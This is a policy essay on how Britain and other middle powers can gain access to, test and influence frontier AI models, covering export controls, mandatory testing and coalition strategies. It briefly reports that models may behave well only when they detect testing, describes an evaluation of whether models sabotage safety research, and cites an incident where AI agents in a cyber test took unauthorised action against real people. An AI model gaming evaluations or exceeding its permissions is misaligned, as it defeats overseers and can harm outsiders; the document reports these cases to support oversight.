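The White House withdrew the request after 17 days. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models again, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". British officials may well have persuaded the Americans to relent, and a government without an institute would have had no access to restore. But the episode also showed that access requires the US government's consent as well as the company's. The June restriction on foreign use of Anthropic's models had already suggested this.

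Even with full access, AISI cannot stop a release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company and the institute disagree about whether a model is safe. Nor does it guarantee that a company will disclose incidents.

Testing is also technically difficult because newer models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use, and a model that behaves well only during tests will appear safer than it is. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes how researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models would sabotage safety research. They built a simulated workplace realistic enough that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish it from real use. The study still lists evaluation awareness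 as a limitation, and future models may be able to recognise the simulation. Tests can also go wrong in other ways. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AI agents in one of its cyber tests in July 2026 took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, with no known harm.

### Whether to make testing mandatory

The MPs propose legislation to solve the access problem. The ten gaps they identify in British AI policy include having no legal power to obtain models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims and no power to halt deployment. They argue that an elected government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. Sunak, who built the voluntary system, made a related point when he told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

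Some company leaders support part of this. At the Security Council meeting, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both called for common international standards for testing frontier models. Amodei also wanted systems that would let states assess the models and verify that others were keeping their commitments. Common standards would spare companies a different test in every country, but they would not by themselves let a government refuse a release.

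In October 2026 the British government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). It would apply when a model was a critical supplier to an essential service, such as an energy company. Yet in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing of advanced models. He warned that if Britain regulated alone, it could lose access to technology developed overseas (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). The two positions are compatible if ministers want a power to use in particular cases rather than a duty on every developer.

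Some evidence supports Reynolds's concern. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. But the UK had no law on frontier AI safety, so a testing requirement cannot explain the British delays. The difference of four percentage points between the EU and the UK is a better guide to how tighter rules might affect releases, but still a rough one, because the two differ in many other ways.

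A stronger objection is that a British law might not have helped in September. Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in the UK, so a rule about models on the British market would not have covered it. A wider law could have required access to the model, but Anthropic would have had to choose between following a British order and following a request from its own government. The MPs recognise that most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction, and recommend an international convention alongside domestic law. They have asked for evidence on how the UK could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure that convention.

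## How much bargaining power middle powers have

The British government would need US support to secure an international convention on testing, and it would be more likely to get that support if it had something the United States needed. In June 2026 the US government showed its allies how much they depended on it.

### The June cut-off

On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Fable 5, which was open to the public, and the more powerful Mythos 5. The company would need a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either model, and this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

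In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (law firm Mayer Brown, 2026) traces the order to a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a rule against helping foreign military intelligence services. The rule names countries such as China and Russia. The Commerce Department had never before used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner, allies included, and it had not previously treated remote use of software as an export.

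Allied governments objected within days, but each tried to regain access on its own. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that the UK asked for an exemption and the US government refused. At the G7 summit in Evian, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access, and Macron said France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he also explored with G7 leaders and technology executives whether "trusted partners" could deploy the models. The EU opened talks with the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) notes that the EU had to negotiate with the government that could turn the models off instead of the company that made them.

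On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described the approved partners as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the change to security commitments by Anthropic. In a post reported by Fortune (2026), US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick likewise credited two weeks of work with the company. Neither account attributes the decision even partly to allied protests.

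The UK government was refused an exemption even though its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The cut-off also hurt the United States, because American customers lost the models too. If AI companies learn to check nationality quickly, a future administration could cut off foreigners with much less harm to Americans.

### Leicht's objection

Anton Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* makes the best-developed case against trying to influence frontier AI from outside. Leicht addresses AI safety advocates who lobby middle-power governments in the hope of changing how American and Chinese companies develop their models. He thinks this hope was always doubtful and is now untenable.

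The EU's AI Act is the most serious attempt to do this by law. Leicht considers the safety chapter of the Act's code of practice an effective tool, but doubts that the EU will enforce it once it becomes a real burden. A developer could then ask the US government for help, and European governments fear American retaliation. Leicht also doubts that the EU rules add much to SB-53, California's law on transparency for frontier developers. He expects even less from appeals at the UN for "red lines", since the UN cannot force a major power to do anything.

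Leicht attributes the change to AI now getting too much attention, since foreign rules work best when few people are watching. Mid-level officials can then agree on technical requirements, companies adapt to them, and by the time politicians notice, the rules are hard to remove. The EU's data protection law succeeded in roughly this way. Leicht doubts that even a Democratic administration would welcome European regulation of American companies.

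He also thinks the attempt does harm. American opponents can dismiss safety measures as European imports, and talk of constraining the United States from abroad makes treaties harder to reach. In middle powers, advocates lose credibility when they ask governments to use scarce leverage on a global cause. Some advocates have been reluctant to support European data centres and frontier models because these might add another competitor to the AI race, a position unlikely to win support from a government worried about falling behind.

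Leicht wants advocates to help make AI deployment go well in their own countries. Criminals may target rich countries whose governments are slow to prepare, and a government that cannot regulate the models can still pay for defences. Middle powers are also more exposed to economic disruption than the US. If AI replaces workers, the US government can tax the American companies that profit, while other countries may lose that income abroad. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

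### The case for acting together

The June cut-off supports Leicht's view of who has power, but it also raises a problem for the remedy. A country that builds frontier AI into its hospitals and ministries has more to lose if access is cut off. Successful deployment therefore depends on reliable access, which governments also have to bargain for.

Brookings argues that middle powers should act together. Europe, Japan and South Korea together have enough money, industrial data and customers to keep some independence, although none of them alone could match the United States. Under its proposal, they would concentrate on AI for settings such as power grids, hospitals and railways, where buyers care more about who controls a system than about its price. Governments would make binding promises to buy from one another's companies, giving them the revenue to grow.

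The main weakness is a lack of money. Brookings estimates that a credible effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could supply tens of billions. In July 2026 the European Commission offered up to €10 billion of public money for large AI computing centres and hoped to attract at least €20 billion from investors.

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that the UK should lead in helping them do so. In a small example of such cooperation, the UK and Canada agreed in October 2026 to share information about frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They need leverage over the United States only where this work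 depends on access to American models.

The larger ambition does need American consent. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) wants the UK to use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against losing control of AI, but accepts that it needs support from the United States and China. That concedes much of Leicht's point. Leicht allows that middle powers might influence AI development again if they first became stronger by pursuing their own interests, which is close to what Brookings recommends. The two sides disagree more about how much influence this could eventually bring than about what to do now.

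### What middle powers could withhold

Middle powers supply things the American AI industry needs. Leicht agrees that countries with a strong position in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but says that using it would be "economically suicidal". How true that is depends on what they withhold.

**Dutch chipmaking machines.** The Dutch company ASML is the world's only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography systems, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. If the Dutch government blocked exports, existing chips would keep working and factories could keep using the machines they had. AI companies would be hurt gradually, over years, as chipmakers failed to expand. The first companies hurt would be Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung, and the Netherlands would want Taiwan's and South Korea's support. The United States could respond with its export rules, which already cover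 some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology.

**Korean memory chips.** An embargo on South Korean memory chips would have a faster effect. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly, and the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung are leading suppliers. Their American rival, Micron, could not replace them quickly. But chips are among South Korea's most important exports, and the country relies on the United States for its defence. Brookings expects that even a carefully framed middle-power effort could lead the US government to threaten licence conditions on advanced processors, trade measures against semiconductors, or pressure through security ties. An embargo would surely provoke a harsher response.

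**Japanese materials.** Japanese companies supply silicon wafers and the light-sensitive chemicals that chipmakers use to print circuits. Factories hold stocks, so an export ban would take time to work, but some of these materials are hard to replace. A ban would also give customers a reason to find other sources. When Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by investing in domestic production and other suppliers. Japan would also risk losing its supply of American processors, on which its own AI plans depend.

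**Market access and regulation.** The EU can bar a company from selling a model that breaks the AI Act. Regulators can escalate this threat more gradually than an embargo, by demanding documents or imposing a fine before they ban anything. Brookings finds that access to the European market has already changed the behaviour of large American technology companies. A ban would cost a developer revenue, but European businesses would also lose the model, as they did in June. The threat therefore works best when compliance is cheap for the developer, and would be much weaker against a company that had to give up a major advance to comply.

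**Energy, capital and talent.** The United Arab Emirates used its money and energy to become the first international partner in Stargate, a huge American data-centre project. Chatham House regards the country as a valued partner that gained access to advanced models, although it still depends on American technology. Other countries with cheap power or large investment funds could seek similar deals, but companies can look elsewhere if the terms are too demanding. Talent is even harder to withhold because researchers choose their own employers. Chatham House considers Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind a major strategic loss for the UK, which might have kept control of the company by blocking the sale.

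These assets are more useful for securing access than for writing rules. Chatham House advises countries to trade specialised capabilities for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. Such a bargain is believable because both sides lose if it breaks down. A South Korean threat to stop memory chip shipments unless American companies accept independent testing is much less believable, since South Korea would suffer immediate losses for a benefit shared with the whole world. Brookings advises against using supply-chain positions to apply pressure at all, because this would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid.

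### Why coalitions are hard to hold together

A joint threat would spread the harm from retaliation across its members, but the United States could offer any one of them a better deal. Preferred access to a frontier model is valuable partly because rivals lack it. Britain's request for an exemption in June was sensible for Britain, but if the United States had granted it, Britain would have had less reason to support the other allies.

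Governments also compete for investment. Brookings describes EU members arguing over who will host computing centres, whose company will lead and who will pay. Japan and South Korea had already joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, when the EU joined in late June. France had at first opposed joining, and the EU joined within weeks of the cut-off, so a shared grievance against American policy was evidently not enough to keep it out.

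The members want different kinds of independence. "Sovereign AI" can mean training a national model, controlling the data and computers that run a foreign one, or owning a useful part of the supply chain. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge describes how the UK's Sovereign AI unit invests in companies such as Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design firm founded by Google's parent company. Vietnam wants to raise its share of the global market for assembling, packaging and testing chips from 1% to 8% in ten years. Both are reasonable industrial policies, but they give the two governments little reason to make the same demands of an American AI company.

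Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* argues that middle powers share little beyond a wish to avoid permanent dependence, and do not always trust one another enough to pool resources or accept common rules. A small group with a narrow purpose has a better chance of cooperating. For example, the UK and Canada can coordinate AI evaluations without first agreeing on trade or industrial policy.

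### Choosing a strategy under uncertainty

Chatham House's four strategies reflect these differences:

| Strategy | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Specialise in part of the supply chain | The Netherlands, with ASML | Technology or markets change, or a foreign company buys the key asset |
| Align with a superpower | United Arab Emirates | The superpower changes its priorities |
| Share resources with other countries | European Union | Members do not trust one another or keep to the agreement |
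| Hedge across several suppliers | Japan | High costs, and suspicion from every side |

The June cut-off weakened the case for aligning with a superpower, because close allies lost access too. Chatham House had already advised aligned states to put guarantees in writing, including the conditions under which the superpower could suspend them. Hedging worked better, because a government with a second supplier could still keep its services running.

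The best choice also depends on how the technology develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), builds four scenarios by varying how fast the best models improve and how far they stay ahead of open-source and other cheap alternatives. The paper calls this gap the "frontier premium".

In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large. The United States has the means and the motive to restrict its best models, and a middle power may best protect itself by controlling something the American AI industry cannot do without. The other scenarios, "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Adopt for Advantage", cover the remaining combinations of speed and gap. Evidence about the gap is mixed. Brookings describes Chinese models close to the frontier that anyone can obtain very cheaply, while the June order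 shows that American officials thought their best models worth restricting.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that supply-chain leverage is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most. When the right choice is unclear, they recommend gathering information, keeping options open and hedging against the worst outcomes. This is sound advice for the Netherlands or South Korea, which already have such leverage, but harder to follow for a country starting from nothing. Taiwan was already investing in semiconductors by the early 1980s and needed decades to become indispensable, but in Chokepoint World a newcomer would have little time.

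Gideon Rachman is more pessimistic. In his column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (24 November 2026), he argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. He was writing after the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen, a meeting he found both inconsequential and chilling. If the great powers deal with one another directly, they have less need for a middle power to host their talks. But they agreed on nothing significant in Shenzhen, so the meeting does not show that they can manage without a host.

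### A coalition to deter superintelligence

Under the most ambitious proposal, middle powers would use economic pressure, and ultimately force, to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and colleagues, from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, published it in late 2025. They argue that middle powers cannot win a race to superintelligence and might not survive one as independent states, even if an ally won.

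Under one proposal, middle powers would sign a binding agreement without waiting for the United States or China. It would take effect once the members represented at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If a country pursued dangerous research outside an agreed verification system, all members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then sanctions, and eventually complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

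The plan is meant to solve the coalition problem by fixing the red lines and penalties in advance, so that no member has to act alone. Pressure is also meant to grow with membership, because if one superpower joined, the other would face isolation from most of the world economy.

Even the entry threshold would be hard to meet. The EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together produce well over a fifth of the world's output but have less than a tenth of its population. The coalition would therefore need India or several other populous countries. India did not sign either of the autumn declarations, which would have required far less of it.

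The early penalties are more credible than the later ones. Members could restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, although they would lose a lot by doing so and the United States could reward any country that broke ranks. A threat to attack a nuclear-armed superpower would be credible only if the government making it believed that the research was more dangerous than the war that might follow, and the superpower believed that the government would act. Leicht thinks the paper correctly identifies how much pressure would be necessary, but doesn't think governments would realistically agree to a plan with no way out and large rewards for defecting.

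The proposal's supporters answer that governments would accept these costs if they believed superintelligence could kill everyone or end their countries' independence. This is logically sound, but it makes the plan depend on persuading many governments of the danger early enough. The proposal acknowledges that timing is critical. A superpower that thought it was close to a decisive advantage might accept even complete isolation, so the threat of isolation would become less effective as the danger grew.

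*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has the same goal but starts with the United States and China. In its proposal, both countries are essential, and an agreement must accommodate their strategic interests. Together, it argues, they could bring other developers into the agreement or stop them. This approach does not rely on threats that middle powers might never carry out, but it requires US and Chinese consent from the start, which middle powers have so far been unable to secure.
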